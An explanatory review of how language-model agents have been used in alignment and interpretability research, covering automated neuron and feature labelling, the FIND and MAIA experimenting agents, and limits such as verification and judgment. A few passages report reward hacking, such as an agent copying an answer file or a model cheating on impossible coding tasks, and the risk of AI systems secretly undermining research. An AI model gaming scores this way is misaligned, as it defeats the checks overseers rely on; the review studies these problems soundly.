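# Early AI agents in alignment and interpretability research, and what limited them

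## Which parts of safety research were handed to AI, and what can limit them?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and test whether they do. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Since 2023, both groups have handed parts of their work to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first, the models wrote labels for single components of a network. By 2026, they were proposing training methods, running the experiments and drafting papers. The amount of sound research this produced, and what limited it, vary a good deal with the kind of task.

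The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI models to flatter or validate their users, even when that means giving them inaccurate information. A researcher running a small alignment study to reduce sycophancy might write a few hundred questions in which the user first offers a wrong answer ("I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, is that right?"), count how often the model agrees, train the model further on examples of polite correction, and count again. This study would measure the model's behaviour without examining what goes on inside it. Alignment work currently tends to concentrate on behaviour, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

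Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer into a new number, called its activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. To show that a neuron tracks quotation marks, a researcher records its activity over a lot of text, checks whether it changes where a quotation opens and changes back where the quotation closes, and then looks for passages where the guess fails. This is manageable for one neuron, but a large language model can have millions.

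### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can describe an experiment but not run one. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a scaffold, that gives it instructions and tools such as a command line, web search and access to a cluster of chips. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. Because a model can take in only so much text at a time, the scaffold usually also provides a memory, which may be just a file of notes.

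In the sycophancy project, an agent could start the training run, read the error message if the run crashed for lack of chip memory, change a setting and start again while the researcher slept. Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition of an agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition for research, requiring that the system, not a person, select the next action within at least one stage of the work. By that standard, the neuron labellers of 2023 were hardly agents, because a fixed program called the language model at fixed points and the model did not choose what happened next.

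### The stages of a project

An empirical project in alignment or interpretability has about seven stages. The researcher chooses a question, such as whether a model flatters more when the user claims to be an expert, and forms a hypothesis about the answer. They then design an experiment, in this case by writing matched questions with and without the claim of expertise. After running the experiment and analysing the numbers, the researcher has to check the result, for instance by reading a sample of the model's replies to see whether those counted as agreement really did agree with the user. Finally, they decide what to do next, which may mean dropping the question.

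Ding and colleagues instead divide research into ten stages, with separate ones for reading the literature, coding and writing up. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, count eight and include making posters and slides for the paper. They also stress that the order is not strict, since a reviewer's objection can send a finished paper back to the experiment stage, and that an early error can grow as later stages build on it. For example, an agent that misreads the question may do every later step correctly and still produce nothing useful.

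The main kinds of system took over different stretches of this sequence:

| Date | Kind of system | Stages it carries out | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neuron labellers: describe in words what makes a neuron active | Hypothesis, part of the checking | The neurons, the procedure and the score |
| 2023–24 | Interpretability agents: pick test inputs for a network component and revise their description of it | Hypothesis to analysis, and what next | The component and the tools |
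| 2024–26 | Paper-writing pipelines, or "AI scientists": take a topic through to a manuscript | All seven in some form | A topic, often a template or starting code |
| 2025–26 | Auditing agents: question and probe a model to find a hidden flaw | Hypothesis to analysis, and what next | The model and the tools, and in tests the flaw itself |
| 2026 | Method-searching agents: invent and try out training methods | Hypothesis to analysis, and what next | The problem, the data and the score |
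| 2026 | Repair agents: train known failures such as sycophancy out of a model | Hypothesis to analysis, and what next | The list of failures and the tests for them |

The paper-writing pipelines came from general machine-learning research and only sometimes dealt with safety. One of the four projects in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) was about safety. It tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards.

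Humans kept control of the first stage of the research in nearly every case. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe this as the natural early form of automation, in which agents improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while humans set the targets and judge what the evidence shows as a whole. They caution that work which looks fully specified still contains many small decisions. An agent told to search a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous reply, and each of these choices can affect whether the experiment is valid.

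Searching for methods and repairing failures both tend to be done by hill-climbing, in which the agent changes something, keeps the change if a fixed score rises, and tries again. The agent can do this around the clock without needing to know why a change helped, but it can't do it without a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers repair agents, therefore includes the caveat that its results come from tasks measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits and may not carry over to open-ended research.

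Hill-climbing has two well-known hazards. The first is that among five hundred variants, a few will score well just because they happen to suit the particular questions in the test. Researchers usually guard against this with a held-out test, a set of data or scenarios hidden from the agent and used only for the final check. The second hazard is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way its designers did not intend. In the sycophancy project, an agent might find the file of expected answers and train the model on it, or train the model to contradict whatever a user says, which earns full marks if every user in the test is wrong. A held-out test exposes the copied answers, but it doesn't expose the contrarian model if all the users in its questions are wrong too.

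Bowkis and colleagues cite a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4.7, given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, tried to cheat 45% of the time. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three automated projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports a milder problem in which the models often misunderstood the spirit of the task when a metric was used in place of the real question.

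### Four candidate limits

Compute is the hardware, software and data-centre capacity used for AI work. A research agent needs it both to run its language model and to run the experiments it launches. Kong and colleagues report that a system called FARS used 11.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) over 228 hours to produce 100 papers, or 114 million tokens per paper. They also report that another system, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments on graphics chips in one night. Research can be expensive even when the agent is cheap to run, because large training experiments can cost far more than the agent itself.

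Bengio and colleagues define reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed. In research, this means that the code should implement the method described in the write-up, and the numbers in the paper should come from the run. The errors Kong and colleagues list include generated code that runs without crashing but implements the wrong algorithm.

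Research judgment is the ability to decide which questions, experiments and data are worth pursuing, and when to give up or start again. Ding and colleagues distinguish it from execution, arguing that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment. In an essay on his website, David Demitri Africa argues that judgment is the main bottleneck on alignment research now that AI is rapidly taking over execution. For him, judgment includes turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as turning "does the model flatter people?" into a count of how often the model agrees with wrong answers. He thinks AI can suggest such translations, but a human has to judge whether they capture the original worry, and he does not expect that to change within 18 months.

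Verifying a result means establishing that it is true and that people interpret it correctly, which is much harder for some tasks than for others. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is checkable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future model, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may differ. They expect alignment to contain more fuzzy work than ordinary AI development does, because nobody can release a dangerous model to find out whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how informative those are. Ding and colleagues find that checks are strongest around coding and execution and weakest at the start of a project, when someone decides what is worth studying,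 and at the end, when someone decides whether a result is real.

These four limits don't include a shortage of researchers, although Anthropic calls that the bottleneck in its 2026 account of agents that search for methods. It says there are far more promising directions than researchers to work on them. But researchers spend time writing code, choosing questions and checking results, and it matters which of these lacked time. Anthropic's plan depends on this distinction, since agents are to take the well-specified problems and free people for the vaguer ones that most need human judgment.

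Some proposed obstacles fall outside the four. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats evaluating research and supplying resources, including compute, as separate conditions for success. He adds another condition, that either the AI systems are not secretly working to undermine the research or people find a way to get good work out of them anyway. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* places the main barrier in institutions, which would have to build the capacity to use automated research. That claim is about the whole field over years, so it could be true even if every individual project stopped for lack of something else.

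A factor limits research output if more of that factor, with everything else held fixed, would improve the output. Output here means sound and useful findings. FARS produced 100 papers, but that count doesn't show how many of their findings were sound or useful.

It is easy to test whether compute is the limit by giving the same agent ten times the compute budget and checking whether its results improve. To test judgment, an experienced researcher can choose the questions and leave the rest to the agent. Holding everything else fixed is harder when a new model comes out, because a better model usually makes fewer slips and also picks better experiments, so an improved result doesn't show which of the two had been the limit.

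Several factors can limit output at once, and they can change as a project grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent proposes 40 training methods a day against sycophancy, and the team has enough chips to try five of them. A bug spoils one run in five, and the researchers can check 15 results a day and catch every bug. The team then gets four sound results a day. Doubling the chips would raise that to eight, so compute limits output. Removing the bugs would raise it to five, so reliability also limits output, though by less. Adding checkers would not help, because the researchers can already check every result. If the team quadruples its chips, it can do 20 runs a day, but the researchers can check only 15 of them. They confirm 12 results, and five runs wait to be checked. More chips would now only lengthen the queue, while another checker would shorten it. Verification has replaced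 compute as a limit, even though the agent has not changed.

A team can also mistake one limit for another. Suppose an agent reports that a method taught a model to judge users' claims on their merits, because its agreement with wrong answers fell from 40% to 10%. The report could be false because the script scored the wrong copy of the model, or because the script worked but the method produced a contrarian model, which disagrees with everyone. The report would look the same in both cases. A careful second run would correct the first error, but the contrarian model would pass again. The Arcadia Impact post supports this concern, since independent reruns of its projects converged on the same strategies and the same failures. If the team blamed carelessness and switched to a more careful agent, it would get the same false report. Testing the model on questions in which the user is right would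 expose the problem.

The missing questions were a failure of judgment if any competent researcher would have thought of them in five minutes. But if nobody yet knows how to write a test that separates an honest model from one that only looks honest, the failure was one of verification, and better judgment in running the project would not have saved the result. Bowkis and colleagues think much of alignment research is in that position.

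## Can a language model explain what a neuron does?

The largest early attempt to explain neurons with a language model was *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's post announcing the paper presents the work as part of a plan to automate alignment research. The team expected the explanations to improve as language models did, so that the method would keep up with AI development.

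### Explain, simulate, compare

The researchers first ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and recorded how active each neuron was at every token. For each neuron they kept the 20 texts with the highest activity, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) class notes on the paper. GPT-4 received these texts as lists of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activity on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responded to. One phrase, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

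GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It received only the phrase and some text, and had to predict the neuron's activity at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

Take the label about movies and a six-word sentence, with invented numbers:

| | The | actor | parked | outside | the | cinema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activity | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
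| Predicted activity | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

To get the correlation, we subtract 2, the average of both rows, from every number. We then multiply the two differences for each word and add up the products. "Actor" contributes 4 × 1 = 4, "cinema" contributes 4 × 7 = 28, and each of the other four words contributes (−2) × (−2) = 4, for a total of 48. Next, we square the differences and add them up within each row, which gives 48 for the true row and 66 for the predicted row. Finally, we divide the total by the square root of the product of these two sums, so the score is 48 / √(48 × 66), or about 0.85. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activity would score about 0.

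Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random sentences might not activate a given neuron at all. The researchers therefore mixed random texts with texts on which the neuron was very active. In a stricter test, they replaced the neuron's real activity with the predicted values while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. An explanation scores 1 if nothing changes, and 0 if the probabilities change as much as they do when the neuron is fixed at its average value. Because this test took a lot of compute, they mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activity, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with high scores, in case GPT-4 was writing phrases that helped GPT-4 predict the activity but made no sense to a human reader.

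The OpenAI team labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the average score as 0.151 and note that scores in most layers clustered near zero. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and they fell steeply when OpenAI tried larger models, although the method was meant for the largest ones.

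GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by contractors OpenAI hired for comparison, though better than those from smaller language models. Its explanations scored higher when it generated possible counterexamples and revised each explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

OpenAI acknowledged several limitations. A short phrase may not capture a neuron's complicated behaviour, and some neurons may represent concepts that humans have no word for. The labels also described only the text that activates a neuron, not its effect on the model's output. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, but it would get the same label either way. Each label also describes a correlation in a particular body of text, so it may not hold for other kinds of text.

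### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether labels that score at least 0.8 are good. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that they counted at or above that score. If a label is right, the neuron should be active on everything the label covers and on nothing else, and they tested these two conditions separately.

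For the first half, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the second half, the researchers searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each passage fitted the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but inactive on one about buying groceries on Thursday. The labels did contain information, since the real pairs of labels and neurons scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while labels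 paired with random neurons scored zero.

That combined measure had a correlation of only 0.1 with the explanation score. The correlation may be weak partly because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to look weaker within a narrow range. Still, these are the labels a user would trust most, and among them a higher score was almost no help in telling which were right.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a high score. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001", the label is wrong for half of what it covers. But the explanation score used just ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activity and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000". If, say, one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a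 perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a neuron changes the model's behaviour in the way the neuron's label implies. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers recorded a neuron's activity on "The year after 2000 is" and substituted that value while the model processed the 2023 prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the model should then answer 2001. They ran two such tasks for each of four common kinds of label (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together covered 27% of all labels. They changed single neurons as well as groups of neurons with related labels.

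On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. They did better than random only on numbers. Neurons that the researchers chose by measuring activity directly had a much larger effect on every task, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels were a poor way to find them. The researchers also found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as predicted, so even perfect labels would have described parts that do little on their own.

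Some labels were also ambiguous. One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", which leaves the reader to decide how close the relation must be. A labeller can always broaden a label until it is hard to prove wrong, but this also makes it less useful. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, since anyone can run a program and see exactly which inputs it covers. They grant that the existing labels can help researchers form hypotheses.

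### From neurons to features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example responds to vehicles as well as films, so its true activity on "parked" is 6. The label about movies is now correct but incomplete, and its score on the sentence drops from 0.85 to 0.60. Adding "and vehicles" to the label would fix this. If the neuron had a dozen unrelated triggers, the label would become a list, and the 20 most activating texts might show only two or three of those triggers.

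To separate these meanings, researchers train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity inside a language model. Its encoder turns the activity at a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the original activity from that list. Because only a few entries can be used at a time, training favours entries that each stand for something that recurs in the data. These entries are called features. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. A neuron that responded to films and vehicles might contribute to two features, one for each.

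*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an autoencoder has to be very large to capture all the concepts a language model represents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders with up to 262,000 features for a single place in a model, too many for any team to label by hand. Fewer than 60 of these features were active at any one token. To label a feature, the pipeline, built mostly at the research group EleutherAI, gave the open language model Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages in which the feature was active. One feature was active on "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the model labelled it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

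The pipeline also scored labels differently. The 2023 simulator had to predict a neuron's activity at every token. Paulo and colleagues set a simpler task, in which a model uses the label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. In their detection test, the model judges a whole passage. Given the label about returning, it should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject a passage about frozen pizzas. In the fuzzing test, some words in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the right ones. The researchers scored each label on 100 active passages, drawn equally from every level of activity, and 100 inactive ones.

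Detection scores can differ a lot between labels. In one autoencoder, the label for a feature for feminine pronouns and other words indicating a female presence scored 0.95, where guessing would get about 0.5. Another feature's label scored 0.68. It began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers a large share of English words.

When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, the fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the old simulation score and 0.59 for detection. The gain was modest, but the new tests cost so much less that the team could use far more passages per feature. With the wider sample, they found that the usual method of giving the explainer only the most activating passages produced specific labels that failed on passages with weaker activity. Scoring the labels on only the top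 passages would not have revealed this.

Some features had poor labels because the explainer worked from the text that activates them rather than from their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it. To test labels for such features, they strengthened the feature, had the model generate text, and measured how much that text raised the probability a second model assigned to the label. Features that did badly on fuzzing did slightly better, on average, on this test. The test partly addresses both Huang and colleagues' demand for causal evidence and OpenAI's own concern about downstream effects.

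The inactive passages are still a weak point. If they come from random text, most are about unrelated subjects, so even a label that is much too broad will pass. In a post, EleutherAI makes this criticism of its own tests as well as of simulation. Checking whether the label about returning is too broad requires a passage on a related subject, such as moving forward, rather than one about frozen pizzas.

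### A trained labeller

At Transluce, Choi and colleagues still worked with neurons. They labelled all 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Their main idea was to write many labels and keep the best. For one neuron, four of a language model's suggestions (technical terms, official documentation, certain capital letters, and words about stability) scored below 0.3. A fifth, word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The team trained a small simulator to do this scoring with less computation, then trained the explainer on the best labels so that it would write better ones at the first attempt.

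The researchers compared the automatic labels with a human expert's labels for 100 neurons. The expert, one of the researchers and the best of four people who tried, spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could use the simulator to improve the labels. The automatic labels had an average score of 0.61 on new texts, compared with 0.55 for the expert's. A year and a half earlier, GPT-4 had scored lower than humans in the same kind of comparison.

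The comparison between the expert and the machine was uneven. The expert tried about three labels per neuron, while the machine had 25 attempts. The simulator had also been trained on labels written by a similar explainer, so it may have predicted better from labels in that style. When the team used a simulator without this training, the machine still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, with an average of 0.38 against the expert's 0.34. Both averages had fallen by more than a third, although the labels were the same. Transluce's 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 therefore can't be compared directly, because an explanation score depends on the simulator as well as the label, and the neurons and texts also differed.

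Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activity that mean nothing to a human reader, and give labels higher scores for matching them. They also used 20 of the most activating texts for every five random ones, so the objection about "2001" still applies. A version of this problem appeared when people began to use the labels, as some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text. The team concluded that scoring should also include related text on which the neuron stays inactive.

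### Labels as a starting point

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes the human checks too, observing that most studies have raters judge only whether a label matches the most activating inputs, and that the ratings are noisy and expensive to collect. If the raters see the same top passages used for the automatic score, a label can pass both checks even if it is wrong for all other inputs. The paper proposes ways to cover a wider range of inputs at lower cost.

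Recent work treats a label written in a single pass as a first guess. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, regard such labels as better for exploration than for firm explanation, and built an agent that tests and revises them (similar systems are covered in the next section). One feature's first label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After a few tests, the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French, and that the first label had described the topic of the passages but missed their language.

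The French example is better evidence that first labels miss things than the overall win rates are. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original competed against up to four revisions. If an original and four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The ranking also used the same seven measures that had guided the revisions.

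Autoencoder features are also less tidy than the theory suggests. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found a feature for which the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well, and their agent reported both. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists other problems, including features that are never active, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Even a good label for a feature that changes this way may describe that training run more than the model.

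### Explainer, form or score?

In 2023, OpenAI expected better explainer models to produce better explanations. In its own experiments, scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer. In late 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a human's. They had tuned their instructions for Llama, which may have held Claude back. Still, the similar results suggest that the labeller's skill was no longer what mattered most.

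Language models are good at explaining components that have a simple meaning. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment by Chandan Singh and colleagues, who built artificial components that each responded to a known topic and asked a language model to identify the topic. It succeeded for 88% of them, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the available text. The 88% figure may be slightly too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the topics.

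Changing what GPT-4 had to describe made a much bigger difference. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the researchers stopped labelling single neurons and searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. In the layer they chose, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718 with the same explainer. Some of that gain came from the method itself, because the search adjusted each combination to fit GPT-4's predictions. But Paulo and colleagues, who did no such fitting, also found that autoencoder features scored well above neurons. The low scores of 2023 came mostly from trying to summarize neurons that had no short description. A better explainer could not have fixed that, and more computing power would have helped only indirectly, by making larger autoencoders possible.

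Switching from neurons to features eased that limit, and scoring the labels then became the bigger one. A team can now produce a million plausible labels for a few hundred dollars, but knowing which to believe is hard. Of the four candidate limits, this is a shortage of verification, though a mild one. Anyone who doubts a neuron's label can run a sentence through the network and measure the neuron's activity, whereas researchers who want to know what an experiment implies about a future model have nothing to measure yet. Wrong labels survived because the pipelines tested each label on text that was easy to collect rather than on the sentences most likely to prove it wrong.

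## Do agents learn more when they choose their own interpretability experiments?

The neuron labellers of 2023 worked from text selected by a fixed program. A labeller that chose its own inputs could have tried "2001" on the neuron that was active only on "2000", and would have seen that the label was wrong. It is hard to tell whether language models choose inputs well when they study a real network, because nobody has the correct description to compare theirs with. A group at MIT therefore began with components it had built itself.

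*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions that stand in for parts of a network. The agent can't see a function's code, so it chooses inputs, looks at the outputs, and describes what the function does. Some functions do arithmetic, and some rearrange letters. Some imitate a neuron that responds to a hidden concept. For these, the agent sends a word, and a second language model returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the word relates to the concept. Others connect one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and a few of these have a gap, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

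### Functions with known answers

In one run, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried a few emotions and two more vehicles, and got 0.41 for "bicycle" and almost nothing for "airplane". In the next batch, "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" 0.0004. After one more round, which included "motorcycle", "helicopter" and "submarine", GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles.

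Another function drops steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 at around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tried the extremes, found that their outputs differed, and then tested every whole number from −50 to 50. This was a sensible experiment, and the drop was clear in the outputs, which were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. But GPT-4 misread them and reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0. Llama 2, a weaker model, often invented outputs without running the function.

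GPT-4 was the best of the agents but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. To measure how much its own experiments helped, the researchers compared three setups. In the first, the agent experimented without being given any inputs to start from. In the second, a model saw the function's output on ten fixed inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and had to describe the function from those alone. In the third, the agent received the same ten inputs and could then experiment. A separate model scored each description by using it to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

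| | Agent alone | Fixed inputs only | Fixed inputs, then agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, GPT-4 | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Concepts, GPT-3.5 | 39% | 81% | 88% |
| Relations, GPT-4 | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| Relations, GPT-3.5 | 37% | 64% | 68% |

When the agents started with no inputs, they tended to try simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", none of which reveals a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. When GPT-4 was given the ten inputs, running further experiments did not improve its score on concepts but raised its score on relations by 18 points. It was good at refining an idea but poor at finding a first one. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that narrow search limited the agents.

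The agents also missed local exceptions. Some of the arithmetic functions return unrelated values on an interval between 5 and 20 units long, and the instructions warned the agents that such an interval might exist. An agent that tests every 25th number will miss a 5-unit interval four times out of five. Testing all 257 whole numbers in the permitted range would hit every such interval, and the agent could pass many numbers to the function in a single call. More computing power would not have helped an agent that didn't think to do this. The researchers note that in a real network, such an exception could come from a bias in the training data, which a safety researcher would want to find.

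### An agent for vision models

Several of the same researchers then gave an agent real networks to study and a larger set of tools. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, which investigates image-recognition networks. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and writes short Python programs that call the tools.

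A researcher first chooses a neuron and asks MAIA what it responds to. MAIA often begins by requesting the 15 photographs from a standard collection that activate the neuron most. These give it a starting point that the agents in FIND lacked. In each photograph, the region that activates the neuron is clear and the rest is darkened. If the clear regions all contain bowties, one of the paper's examples, the neuron might respond to bowties, formal clothes, or anything tied around a neck.

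To distinguish these possibilities, MAIA prompts an image generator for pictures such as a pet in a bowtie and a child in a bowtie, then measures the neuron's activity on each. If activity is high for both, the wearer probably doesn't matter. MAIA can then have an editing tool replace the bowtie with a plain shirt and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A fall in activity would be evidence that the bowtie was causing it. The editor can also produce pictures that no collection of photographs contains, such as a horse with antelope horns. MAIA logs the results and either tests a new hypothesis or finishes with a description and a short label.

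The researchers tested the labels on 100 neurons from each of three networks. GPT-4 turned each label into prompts for pictures that should or should not activate the neuron, and the researchers measured the neuron's activity on those pictures. MAIA's labels predicted the activity better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a neuron using only the photographs that activate it most. MAIA's labels were often about as good as those of human experts, who labeled a quarter of the neurons with the same tools. But the test pictures were based only on labels from these three methods, so they probably didn't include any trigger that all three had missed.

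For a second test, the team built 85 artificial neurons from software that detects named objects, so it knew what each neuron responded to. Some responded to either of two objects, and others to one object only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who saw the true description preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to an expert's in 53%.

Better labels may just reflect a better language model, since GPT-4V is much more capable than MILAN. A further experiment comes closer to isolating the value of experimenting. It used a network trained to recognise four dog breeds in generated pictures, where each breed tended to appear against one kind of background. The pairings changed in the test pictures, so a network that had learned the background instead of the dog would fail. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked 22 that it judged to respond to a breed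 regardless of background. A classifier using only those 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network.

When GPT-4V chose neurons from fixed photographs and could not run experiments, the result was 69.0%, worse than leaving the network alone. The underlying model was the same, so the gap of almost 15 points is good evidence that experiments helped. But the comparison covers only one network and one set of pictures, and the older MILAN, which also worked from fixed photographs, reached 78.6%. The task may have suited experimentation unusually well, since an agent can test whether a neuron responds to a dog or to the beach behind it by showing the dog in a different place.

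Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA also showed confirmation bias, reading results as support for its existing hypothesis, and drew conclusions from too few examples. To partly counter the bias, MAIA can have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the highlighted regions without being given the hypothesis. The team found that a person still had to steer MAIA around both problems. They also warn that a network may have flaws even if MAIA finds none.

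The image tools caused other errors. The generator sometimes failed when asked for a flagpole without a flag, and the editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. An agent that doesn't notice such a failure will interpret the result as if the experiment had run as intended. MAIA's labels improved when the researchers replaced its image generator with a better one, and they got worse when MAIA could use only photographs or only generated pictures. The team took this as a sign that MAIA was limited more by the quality of its tools than by its skill in using them.

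MAIA also needed a strong language model. *Beyond Top Activations* tried three open models in place of OpenAI's, but they lost track of the images in long prompts and failed to write code that ran. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reuse results from earlier pieces of code. Researchers were still using MAIA in late 2026. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, includes a shortened version of its instructions for small local models, which tells them to keep experiments small and has them conclude after 25 rounds.

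### Finding the feature first

FIND and MAIA's labelling tests both gave the agent a component to explain. In a language model with thousands of features per layer, a researcher also has to choose which feature to look at. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built their agent, InterpAgent, to make this choice too, so a user can ask for features related to Spanish without naming specific ones.

One part of the system, FeatureFinder, runs a set of prompts through the model and records the activity of every feature. It groups prompts that produce similar activity, then checks whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. It discards small differences and corrects for the large number of tests, because some of the thousands of features will look significant by chance. A language model screens the remaining candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. Most of this search is a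 fixed statistical procedure, so the language model mainly decides which prompts to write and which candidates to keep.

The second part, FeatureExplainer, tests each proposed label by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then revises the label where the feature's activity contradicts it. Similar prompts test a label more strictly than random text does. In one run, the initial label failed to identify the language, and the agent corrected it to Spanish verb forms expressing desire. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, which suggests that the agent was mainly narrowing labels that were too broad. But all the prompts are based on the proposed label, so they can easily miss text on other subjects that also activates the feature.

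The features that the system found for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content were all more active on matching prompts than on random ones. This is a fairly weak test, because a feature for technical vocabulary in general might pass it as a code feature. The win rates in the previous section favour the revised labels, so they can't show how much the experiments themselves contributed.

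### Circuits and the tools for studying them

The most direct comparison of an agent with a single pass comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which used a harder task than labelling. Claude Opus 4.1 had to explain circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one task.

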